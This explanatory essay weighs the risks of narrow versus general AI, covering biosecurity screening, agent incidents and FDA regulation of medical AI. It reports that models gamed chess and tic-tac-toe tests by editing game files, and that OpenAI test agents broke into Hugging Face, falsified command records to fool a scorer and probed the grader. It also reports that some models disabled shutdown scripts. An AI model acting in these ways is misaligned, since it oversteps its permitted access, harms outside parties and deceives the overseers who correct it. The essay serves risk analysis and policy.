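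The practical obstacles appear to be substantial. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money, its own laboratories and members with scientific training, yet its attempts to use biological weapons failed. Its chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 was a terrible crime that killed more than a dozen people, but a planetary catastrophe would kill vastly more. One group's failure doesn't prove that later groups would fail, particularly now that biotechnology has improved so much.

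Companies that make DNA to order are one place to intervene. Murphy, Wheeler and Horvitz, in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, describe DNA synthesis as a choke point because it turns digital designs into physical instructions for making proteins. Many suppliers use software that checks each order for sequences of concern.

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Science, 2025), Bruce Wittmann and colleagues in a Microsoft-led team tested that software against altered versions of known harmful proteins, which they made with AI design tools. Thousands of the altered versions passed the checks. The team then worked with the screening companies to update the software. GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, reports that the updated software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial.

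Nobody knows whether the altered proteins would have been harmful, because they were computer predictions. But the study found a real gap in a safeguard using narrow models that anyone might have called harmless research tools, and it led to a repair before any known attack. In a comment published by the Science Media Centre, an expert identified a harder problem. Screening software looks for known proteins of concern, and it will be difficult to predict which entirely new ones might be dangerous.

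Screening can't help if a supplier doesn't do it. In June 2026 an open letter called on governments to make screening mandatory and require suppliers to keep records.

### What happened when novices went into a laboratory

The need for laboratory skill is another obstacle, and many people worry that chatbots will remove it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. The trial tested general-purpose language models, not design tools, so it is relevant to the practical work that comes after a design.

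The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants used harmless materials to work on tasks that together simulated making a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions and nobody to ask. The companies' usual safety filters were switched off, so refusals by the filters can't explain the results.

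Four of the 77 people with language models finished the core sequence of three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Chance could easily account for a difference of one person.

The chatbots did seem to help with parts of the work. In one task, growing cells, 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a gap that fell just short of statistical significance. The chatbot group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that access to a chatbot made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that chatbots made success less likely.

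Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because it's easier to learn a physical skill by watching somebody do it. The chatbots also gave wrong answers that beginners struggled to recognise.

The main result does not prove that chatbots make no difference. Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of the internet group to finish, but so few did that the trial lost much of its statistical power. Even if chatbots had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The models tested are also more than a year old. However, the trial was easier than a real attack, because participants were given a working laboratory and a stock of materials and never had to combine the separate tasks into one project.

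By contrast, Zhang (2026) reports in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as those with only the internet. The models often did even better on their own. Bengio and colleagues cite a similar finding that an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of experts on written problems about virology experiments. The contrast with the laboratory trial suggests that knowledge is becoming much easier to get, while the hands-on skill to use it is changing more slowly.

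### General assistants that operate specialised tools

Until recently, the difficulty of using biological design tools protected against their misuse, though their makers hadn't planned it. Choosing the right tool, preparing the data correctly and interpreting the output take training in both biology and computing. A person without that training gains little from downloading even the most dangerous tool.

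General AI could remove this protection, because a user can describe a goal in plain English and an agent can choose and run a specialised program. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), published by RAND, tested seven agents based on language models and found that they could handle the first steps of working with biological tools. It concludes that this could make such tools accessible to people with less expertise. It doesn't establish that an agent can produce a successful design, which Lee and colleagues recommend testing next.

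The Frontier Model Forum separates two effects that a combination of agents and tools might have. It could lower the barriers to entry, so that more people can use abilities that already exist. It could also raise the "ceiling of harm" by letting experts make something worse than they could make before. A rough formula for expected deaths keeps them apart:

expected deaths = A × p × D

Expected deaths equal A × p × D, where A is the number of attempts, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the average number of deaths from a successful attempt. Lower barriers mainly increase A and p, while raising the maximum possible harm increases D. Suppose an assistant doubles the number of attempts and a design tool triples the deaths from each successful attempt. If the same people use both, expected deaths rise sixfold. The increase is much smaller if the assistant reaches only novices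 who can't build anything and the tool helps only experts who never needed an assistant.

Two systems can therefore pass separate safety tests and still be dangerous together. The Forum recommends testing them in combination. It also cites recent experiments suggesting that safeguards inside a biological tool won't be enough by themselves, because a capable agent may ignore, bypass or disable them.

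Laboratory work may not remain a separate obstacle either. Some commercial laboratories already let customers order experiments online, which robots then carry out. The Forum expects that agents may soon coordinate longer stretches of such work. That would help with the kind of manual task that most participants in the novice trial failed. Laboratory companies could still check their customers and refuse suspicious work, much as DNA suppliers do.

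The Forum's members sell general AI and have a commercial interest in how governments regulate it. The Forum also helped to fund the novice trial, though Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over its design or conduct. But the Forum's warning is about its own members' products, which makes it harder to dismiss as self-serving.

### Is narrow expertise enough?

*AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that debates about AGI distract from nearer threats. Transformer accepts that loss of control depends on AGI but says that "narrow expertise in a dangerous domain is enough to cause disaster". Its example is a malicious expert with a powerful biological model. It expects the first society-wide dangers to come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre in everything else, and compares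 such a system to a gun in the hands of a toddler.

Comparing these tools to a loaded gun makes them sound more complete than they are. A loaded gun needs only a pull of the trigger, but a biological design needs a laboratory, materials and someone with the skill to use them. A toddler, like most adults, would only be confused by a protein-design program. Transformer's own example relies on an expert, who brings the broad knowledge that the model lacks.

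Some researchers think the practical barriers are already weak. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that general models can already guide motivated users through developing a biological weapon. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* predicts that the barriers to bioterrorism will fall faster as AI and biotechnology are combined. Other experts whom Bengio and colleagues cite argue that equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures are still serious obstacles for a novice.

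People disagree partly because they have different attackers in mind. The judgements below are rough because nobody has measured most of these effects.

| User | What a design tool could add | What a general assistant could add | Main obstacles that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Very little without help | Explanations, and help with operating specialised tools | Nearly all the practical work |
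| Trained scientist working alone | Designs outside their own speciality | Faster work and advice on unfamiliar steps | Materials, production and the risk of getting caught |
| Well-funded team or government programme | Possibly a more harmful design | Faster work | Mostly fear of retaliation, and of an infection that spreads back home |

The evidence for physical barriers is strongest for novices, whom Hong and colleagues studied. It is weak evidence about experienced teams, for which design could be the hardest remaining step. Such teams are rare, and few of them want to start a pandemic they couldn't contain. But one might be enough to cause a catastrophe, and public studies can't easily measure what secret state programmes can do.

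On current evidence, a specialised biological model can't cause a planetary-scale catastrophe by itself, and nobody has shown that one would let a beginner cause one. But it could plausibly make the worst attack by a capable group worse, unlike an equally narrow chess engine or X-ray classifier. To judge a narrow system's danger, we therefore have to know its field and its likely users, including any general AI that can operate it for them.

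## What changes when a general system is given a narrow task?

A general assistant given the narrow job of running a protein-design program keeps its other abilities. If its operator has given it the tools, it can also write code, search the web or change files. A short instruction therefore doesn't limit a general system the way a list of legal moves limits a chess engine. Researchers have shown this difference using chess.

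### Winning at chess without playing better

In early 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, told seven language models to beat the chess engine Stockfish. TIME (February 2025) describes Stockfish as much stronger than any of the models, so none of them had a realistic chance of winning by legal moves. The models played black, according to Fortune (2025), and entered their moves through a shell, a text window for running commands on a computer. They had a scratchpad for their reasoning, which the researchers could read.

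The shell made this a different problem from the one an engine solves, because a model could enter any other command as well as moves, and the file recording the pieces' positions was on the same computer.

Palisade ran hundreds of trials with each model between 10 January and 13 February.

| Model | Attempts to tamper with the game |
|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 37% of trials, with success in 6% |
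| R1 (DeepSeek) | 11% of trials, with no successes |
| GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Only after the researchers prompted them to |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba) | None without hints |
| o1, o3-mini (OpenAI) | None |

In one chess game it was losing to the engine Stockfish, o1-preview wrote on its scratchpad that the task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then edited the recorded position to give itself a dominant advantage, and Stockfish resigned. About one in six of its attempts to cheat worked, which was far better than its chances of outplaying Stockfish.

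Researchers call this specification gaming, which means meeting a system's literal goal in a way its designers did not intend. The evolutionary algorithm that produced a radio instead of an oscillator also did this, but it had no concept of a radio. In its reasoning, o1-preview wrote about the difference between winning and winning fairly before it acted.

Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, suspects that the cause is reinforcement learning, training in which a model tackles problems by trial and error and its successful attempts shape its later behaviour. He told TIME that training models this way on difficult problems teaches them "to be relentless". That is plausible, but the results are inconclusive, because o1 and o3-mini were also reasoning models and did not tamper with the game.

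The percentages are approximate. Developers change models without telling users, and o1-preview's rate fell during the project, possibly because OpenAI had tightened its safeguards. R1 may have underperformed, since heavy demand on DeepSeek's servers reduced its reasoning time.

### Newer models and a legitimate way out

Palisade later repeated the test with OpenAI's o3 and reported a larger effect. *Winning at All Cost* (2025) found similar behaviour in tic-tac-toe. Models changed the board, the rules or the opponent's program, and when told simply not to lose, they frequently quit the game.

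A model in these tests could only lose or tamper. Gerson and Aditya gave o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro a third choice in both chess and tic-tac-toe. In tic-tac-toe, the model gained 10 points for a win and lost 1 point for a draw or a loss. It could also trade points for a hint giving the best next move, and the number of points required varied between runs.

If one hint is enough to win, a model that gives up h points for it finishes with 10 − h, which is better than losing as long as h is below 11. But tampering earns the full 10 points, so a model that aimed only to maximise its score would never give up points for a hint.

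All three models took hints when the points deduction was small and tampered more as it grew. At 11 points they almost never took a hint. Gemini 3 Pro was the most inclined to tamper and GPT-5 the least. Something other than the score must therefore have affected their choices, and Gerson and Aditya suggest that it might be a bias against cheating. If so, a large enough deduction could outweigh it.

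The two-week project included only 20 games at each price, so the exact rates matter less than the pattern. o3 and GPT-5 also tampered more often after losing a practice game, but merely telling o3 that it had lost had little effect.

General models are still not good at chess. They are weaker than Stockfish, although they can affect much more than a chess game. *Game Arena* (2026) had leading models play one another and rated them with Elo, which converts a gap in ratings into an expected result. Gemini 3 Pro was rated 1325 and o3 1009, which implies that Gemini would take about 86% of the points in a match between them. The Claude 4.5 models' positions steadily worsened as their games went on.

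### Whether it counts as cheating

In *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*, López quotes the biologist Carl Bergstrom, who says it is "anthropomorphizing wildly" to give a model a task and then accuse it of cheating when it uses the moves available to it. Nobody had told the models to stick to legal moves. López argues that if they had broken an explicit rule, that would have been a real failure of alignment, meaning a failure to act as their makers intend.

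The objection has some merit. A programmer who wants to check that Stockfish resigns at the right time might edit the same file, and nobody would call that cheating. An odd instruction, a shell and an unbeatable opponent could reasonably suggest a puzzle about computers rather than a game of chess. But most people who ask for a win at chess mean a win under the rules, and five of the seven models followed those rules without a reminder.

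The comparison with narrow AI doesn't depend on who is right about the word. Nobody has to tell Stockfish to leave its opponent's computer files alone, but the operator of a general agent has to think of that rule, state it and hope that the agent follows it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark for hacking skills. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", data that would prove it had got in. The task was narrow, and the test environment was supposed to be closed. Within days, hundreds of the agents were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

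The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. Some of their tasks were accidentally impossible because the weakness specified in the task didn't provide a way in. Agents looking for another way to pass found that they could leave messages for one another through shared software. About 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

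Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would also check the record of each run and reject any flag obtained improperly. So they tried to learn how the scorer worked from other ExploitGym runs stored at Hugging Face. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI hadn't set up that check, so the agents could have just submitted the flags.

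Fortune (2026) had given a simpler explanation in July, that the models were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues think this was the lesser motive, because many agents were already confident that their tasks had no proper answer. Neither account involves a wish to hurt anyone. However, the agents' reasoning often described the attack as unethical and outside their task, and more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time soon joined in anyway.

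The agents also organised themselves. One agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others ran experiments that might help the rest, at the risk of failing their own tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached some technical milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, although the group never found a general way to fool the scorer.

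These conclusions depend on evidence that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry and could remove confidential details from the report. The investigators spent six days at the company. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts, too many to read, so they relied heavily on AI tools that often made mistakes. They didn't examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

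According to OpenAI, an internal research model was mainly responsible, and the models were running with reduced safeguards. A customer's chatbot would not normally behave this way. However, The Decoder reports that Anthropic had disclosed similar cases of agents escaping test environments to cheat, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

### Which of the five abilities the agents had

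General agents given a narrow task come much closer than an X-ray classifier or a chess engine to having the five abilities that a permanent escape seems to require.

| Ability | o1-preview in the chess test | OpenAI's agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the wider world | Enough to treat the game as a file on a computer | Broad, covering other agents, other companies and the scoring process, but wrong about the scorer |
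| Long-range planning | A few steps | Several days of work divided among hundreds of agents |
| Means of acting | Commands on the test computer | Internet access and control of some of another company's servers |
| Goal that outside events can affect | Winning the game | Getting a passing score |
| Ability to evade correction | The test didn't measure it | Partial |

The last row deserves the most attention. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained altered records, in which a command appeared to do one thing while the agent ran another. These were small trials, and wherever the agents' reasoning explained the purpose, it was to trick the automated scorer, not a person. The agents couldn't erase what was already in the record or prevent Hugging Face from cutting off their access on 13 July. A large share of the runs had ended the day before, for reasons the investigators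 couldn't determine, and the attack had lost its main coordinators.

OpenAI says agents compromised more of its own systems after 13 July, a period the outside investigators didn't cover. But nobody has reported that these agents set themselves up somewhere OpenAI couldn't reach.

METR had examined this possibility a few months earlier at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The main finding, according to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, was that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which they would run without permission, but they did not have the means to make such a deployment robust against a serious effort to shut it down.

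There is also some evidence that AI systems can resist being switched off. Palisade reports that some reasoning models disabled a shutdown script so they could finish their tasks, in some cases after being explicitly told not to. This resembles the chess program with a robot arm. But disabling a script on a test computer is very different from resisting a company, an internet provider and a government that all want a system off.

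### How long a task a model can finish

Persistence is easier to measure than the ability to escape. METR publishes a "time horizon" for each leading model. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its staff first estimate how long each task in a large collection takes a human expert. They then have the model attempt the tasks and fit a curve that relates its success rate to that length of time. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success half the time. A simple curve of this kind is:

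p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person would need for a task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 40 hours and b is 1, the model completes half of 40-hour tasks, 80% of 10-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour tasks. The model may finish a task much sooner than a person would.

METR released a new version in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, a pace that would increase it tenfold in a year.

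These figures are less certain than they look. For its January 2026 edition, METR (2026) had measured how long humans take on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the other 26. The upper end of the plausible range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate, and the trend depended somewhat on the mix of tasks. The November version includes longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities they track are also getting harder to measure.

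The November tests also compared different kinds of work. The same systems could attempt all of it, which no specialised system could, but they were much better at some tasks than at others. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving at tasks such as coding, where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

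Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear answers and that data from OpenAI and Google on real work inside those companies shows much shorter horizons. By his account, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than popular forecasts implied. This is a good reason not to assume that a model with a one-week benchmark horizon can do a week of ordinary office work. It is less reassuring about hacking, because an agent can usually tell at once whether it has got in.

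### The case that ability isn't power

Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who describe generality as a ladder, offer the best-known argument that such abilities need not end in disaster. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that AI may transform society but will remain a tool that people can and should control, and that keeping control won't require drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

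According to a summary, *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between capability (what a system can do) and power (what it can bring about), and argues that humans became powerful through their tools rather than raw intelligence. A model that scores very well on a test has no money, staff or legal authority unless somebody provides them. The essay predicts that most control will stay with people and organisations, and that controlling AI will become a growing part of many jobs.

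Adoption also takes time. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, uses law firms to illustrate three stages of adoption. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when firms start to use the tool widely. Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to take decades, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. That would give people time to notice problems before anyone relied on AI for tasks where a failure could kill millions.

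Their idea of control goes beyond giving a model the right goals. The summary lists measures that don't depend on the AI having good goals: audits, monitoring, fail-safes, circuit breakers like the pause that interrupted the 2010 market crash, and "least privilege", which means giving a program only the access it needs.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe this future as the median outcome and don't attach probabilities to it. Worried readers could therefore agree with them more than people in the debate usually suggest. The median outcome could be mild even if there were a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, and that chance would justify a lot of precautions.

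### The reply from people who expect loss of control

Those who fear loss of control answer that a sufficiently capable agent could use its abilities to gain power. They argue that it could obtain money, computers and human help for itself, so its official permissions wouldn't limit it for long. Ladish told TIME that the behaviour in the chess test is "cute now", but will be much less so in systems that match or exceed people in strategically important fields.

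They also doubt that slow adoption will help, because an AI company can use a new model internally as soon as it exists. METR studied this at Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed how uncertain that figure was.

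The commentator Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this as a sign that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help, may be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. METR's evidence isn't enough to support that conclusion. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mainly used the models as assistants, and before publication the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. The evidence does show that one important group of users didn't take decades to adopt the technology.

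### Both views against the July attack

The attack gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support. About 700 agents with strong hacking skills spent days on a shared project and obtained nothing that got them a passing score. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion before it knew who was responsible. Ordinary security work stopped it, without any breakthrough in alignment. The failures behind it were ordinary too, as OpenAI had reduced the safeguards and the shared software wasn't designed to isolate its users from one another. Limiting access to what the task required, known as least privilege, would have prevented much of what followed.

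Nobody gave the agents access to Hugging Face. They found a working password or similar credential that somebody had exposed on the internet, and used their skills to go further. In this case, their ability gave them a modest amount of power. Slow adoption offered no protection, because the main model had never been on sale. People also didn't use the controls they had. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

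Large numbers of agents make control harder in a way that a test of one agent can't reveal. Imagine that each agent has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. If a company runs 20,000 of them independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86, or 86%.

The probability is invented, but the rest resembles what happened in July, when one agent found the credentials and posted them, and hundreds of others could then use them. A safeguard that fails once in 10,000 times works very well against a single agent, but it is inadequate when many agents share what they find.

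The incident is weaker evidence about the risk of a planetary catastrophe. The July agents showed no plan to survive a determined effort to remove them, and METR's assessment from early 2026 suggests that they couldn't have managed it. More capable agents might manage it, but we can only guess how much more capable they would need to be, because nobody can safely test this in full.

A chess engine stays harmless even if its operator is careless or its instructions are vague. A general agent with a shell and an internet connection is not guaranteed to, however small its task. People have so far contained such agents, but an agent's safety depends on what they allow it to access and how quickly they notice when it goes beyond that.

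## Can a specialised product contain a general model?

Yes, a company can sell software that only reads chest X-rays but is built on a model that can also write computer code and answer legal questions. OpenAI knew that the agents in its hacking test were general models, but a hospital that buys a product labelled "chest X-ray detection" may not know what kind of model it contains, because the label describes only the product's job.

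### Three ways to build an X-ray product

A developer could train a classifier on scans, as the makers of CheXNet did, so that it scores a fixed list of findings.

Another option is to fine-tune a medical foundation model, such as Google's MedGemma, which anyone can download, to write reports. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) describes MedGemma as designed for many clinical tasks, including classifying medical images, answering questions about them and writing chest X-ray reports. Google built it from Gemma, its family of small general-purpose models, and it kept much of Gemma's general ability. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) covers an updated version.

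The quickest option is to rent a general chat model. The product sends each scan to the model over the internet, along with hidden instructions to discuss only chest X-rays. The user might see only an upload button and a finished report.

| | Classifier trained on scans | Fine-tuned medical foundation model | Chat model behind a restricted interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities in the weights | Recognising patterns linked to the listed findings | Interpreting several kinds of medical image, answering medical questions, and some general language ability | Everything the chat model can do, including coding |
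| Who could reach them | Anyone with the product, but there is nothing beyond the scores | Anyone with a copy of the weights, which for MedGemma means the public | The company that runs the model, the product's developer, and any user who gets round the restrictions |
| What the product can act on | The order of a radiologist's worklist | The text of a draft report | Text by default, plus any records, email or web access the developer connects |

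Users can get a product to do only the tasks that its model can do and its interface allows. All three products might offer the same few tasks, in which case they would look identical in a demonstration. If the interface fails and lets more requests through, the classifier can still do only a few tasks, but the user of a rented chat model could gain access to most of what that model can do.

Interfaces sometimes fail because hidden instructions are only text that the model has learned to follow, and a user may be able to override them with other text. If the product has no text box, someone could try writing instructions on the image.

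Not all foundation models are chatbots, though. *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026), an analysis by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get medical software approved, describes Virchow, a model with 632 million weights trained on more than 1.5 million microscope slides. Developers can adapt Virchow to many tasks in pathology, but it can't hold a conversation. A product built on it would contain a more general model than CheXNet, but would still be useless for planning a cyberattack.

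A general model does not make an X-ray product a threat to the planet. Anyone who wants to misuse a popular chat model can open an account with its maker, so they gain little by breaking into it through a hospital's X-ray page. The product adds danger mainly if it gives the model access to something new, such as a hospital's network, or if it lacks safeguards that the maker's own website has. But the product's makers can no longer argue that it is safe because it can only read X-rays.

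### How general models do on radiology tests

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested five leading AI models on 50 difficult cases covering several types of scan. The researchers used each model's reasoning mode through its public website, as a patient or doctor might. Board-certified radiologists got 83% of the diagnoses right, compared with 45% for trainees and 30% for GPT-5, the best of the models.

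With 50 cases, chance could move a score of 30% by about 13 points in either direction, which is too little to explain the gap between GPT-5 and the radiologists. The result is more than a year old. In November 2025 the benchmark's makers reported that Gemini 3 Pro had scored 51%, ahead of the trainees, and general models have improved considerably since then. The cases were deliberately hard, so these percentages don't measure how often a model would be right on an ordinary day's scans.

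A newer test suggests one reason why general models still miss things. In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) gave seven leading systems 32 real cases, each with a feature known to defeat simple pattern-matching, and experts graded all 224 answers. They mainly observed that the models stop reading an image after finding one abnormality. A classifier can't make that mistake because it scores every finding on its list, but it misses anything that isn't on the list.

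ClinEdge is small, and its cases were chosen to be difficult. Four are public, and AI companies are invited to test their models on the other 28. Withholding those 28 keeps the answers out of training data but makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

One rough way to compare broad medical models with specialised ones is to look at how well they write radiology reports. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) lists scores on RadGraph F1, which measures how closely the clinical statements in an AI-written report match those in the radiologist's report, with 100 being a perfect match.

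| Model | Type | Sections written | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIRA-2 | Specialised in radiology reports | Findings | 34.6 |
| Med-PaLM M, 84 billion weights | Broad medical model | Findings | 26.7 |
| MedGemma, 4 billion weights | Broad medical model | Findings and conclusions | 29.5 |
| R2Gen | Specialised in radiology reports | Findings and conclusions | 13.4 |

MedGemma scored much higher than R2Gen, a specialised system from 2020, but MAIRA-2, a specialised system from 2024, scored higher than both broad models. According to the report, the scores may not be directly comparable, because researchers excluded different cases from their tests. MedGemma was also tested on a harder task, writing the conclusions as well as the findings. The table therefore doesn't clearly show whether broad or specialised models are better, and it doesn't include the general chat models that people use every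 day.

How well a product does its job is separate from how many other things it can do, so a hospital can't assume that a product is narrow because it is good at its job, or that a mediocre one is harmless.

### How the FDA separates the two kinds of product

In the United States, the FDA regulates a product according to its intended use, meaning the purpose its maker sells it for. The rules do not classify products by how broad their capabilities are, but the agency does distinguish generative products from others. *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a paper the FDA prepared for its advisers, explains how.

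Non-generative models identify patterns to make predictions. They can outline an organ, classify an image or estimate a risk, and generally give the same output for the same input. Generative models create new content, such as text or images, and may give different answers to the same question. The FDA calls a product a "GenAI-enabled device" only if a generative model is integral to its output or the way it works.

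A foundation model can therefore end up in either kind of product. The FDA gives the examples of a model that finds tumour tissue in a biopsy image and a chatbot that discusses the image and the pathology report. Both could be built on the same foundation model.

Generative products are particularly hard to regulate by intended use. Suppose a company sells software to summarise conversations between doctors and patients. If the software adds a diagnosis that neither of them mentioned, it is doing a different and riskier job from the one the FDA reviewed, although nobody intended it to.

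The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (August 2026), a discussion paper and not a rule or draft guidance, sets out possible solutions. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA would judge risk by how far a product directs or takes action and how harmful a wrong answer could be. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain would rank high, while advice on treating a poison ivy rash would rank low, even though the product only provides information in both cases.

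Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes ten proposed groups of tests. One would check whether a device stays within its scope when users try to trick it, manipulate it emotionally or gradually lead it off the subject over a long conversation. A device that refuses too many legitimate requests would also fail. Another group would check for "premature closure", or settling on an answer too early, which is close to the fault Sharma and colleagues observed.

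The scope test would be useful, but it measures only permitted use. The FDA proposes to evaluate the finished device "and not the foundation model standing alone", so a product could pass with all of a chatbot's abilities still in its weights. That is reasonable for an agency mainly concerned with what happens to patients, but it means FDA clearance wouldn't be evidence that a product's abilities are narrow.

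Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that device makers, too, may have limited access to proprietary information about a model they rent, even though the model can affect what their product refuses to do. The model's owner might also update it without the device maker changing anything. The FDA has suggested a voluntary system in which model developers would send the agency confidential details that device makers could refer to in their applications.

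### What the FDA has authorised

The FDA has cleared several imaging products built on foundation models. In September 2026 it cleared one that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). Earlier that year it had cleared two Aidoc products that flag urgent CT scans.

Nobody has an exact count of devices built on foundation models, because companies don't have to use the term. Innolitics found it in only two of the FDA's published summaries by 1 May 2026, both for Aidoc's products. Its wider count was 14 devices, but it inferred eight of those from press releases, research papers or the number of conditions a product could detect. One of the eight was Paige Prostate, which by Innolitics' own account uses an older design, so 14 is probably too high for the cases it examined, though there could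 be others that nobody has identified. Innolitics thinks companies describe new designs in familiar terms to make substantial equivalence easier to show.

A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive for *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI*, published after the August paper, that the FDA had not yet authorised a generative AI device. But Innolitics reports that in December 2025 the agency cleared UpDoc, a non-imaging product that uses a large language model to talk to patients. Innolitics describes it as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. The FDA may not count UpDoc as generative because the protocol performs the medical function, but the agency hasn't publicly explained the apparent contradiction.

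Several generative imaging products have received the FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation, which gives a company more help from the FDA and faster review but does not allow it to sell the product. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) reports that Cognita's chest X-ray model received it in March, apparently a first for generative AI in radiology. Aidoc's report-drafting tool received it by June and Harrison.ai's by November. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a company press release, says that only 16% of devices with the designation have gone on to receive authorisation.

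These tools already process some patients' scans. The Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026) reports that radiology practices were using unauthorised drafting tools in research studies that ethics boards had approved. Radiologists review the drafts. Harrison.ai says its drafts cut reporting time by 49% in a small pilot study, and that they contained 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed.

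Drafting a report doesn't always require a chatbot. In November 2026, a2z Radiology AI announced European certification for software that checks CT scans for 182 findings, compared with 14 on CheXNet's longest list. The software produces a structured list, which a hospital's reporting system can use to prepare a draft. A product can cover much more of radiology without gaining any ability outside it.

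### Fine-tuning on one task can change behaviour on others

*Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Betley and colleagues, reports an experiment that gives reason to doubt that a general model would become narrow if developers trained it on one task for long enough.

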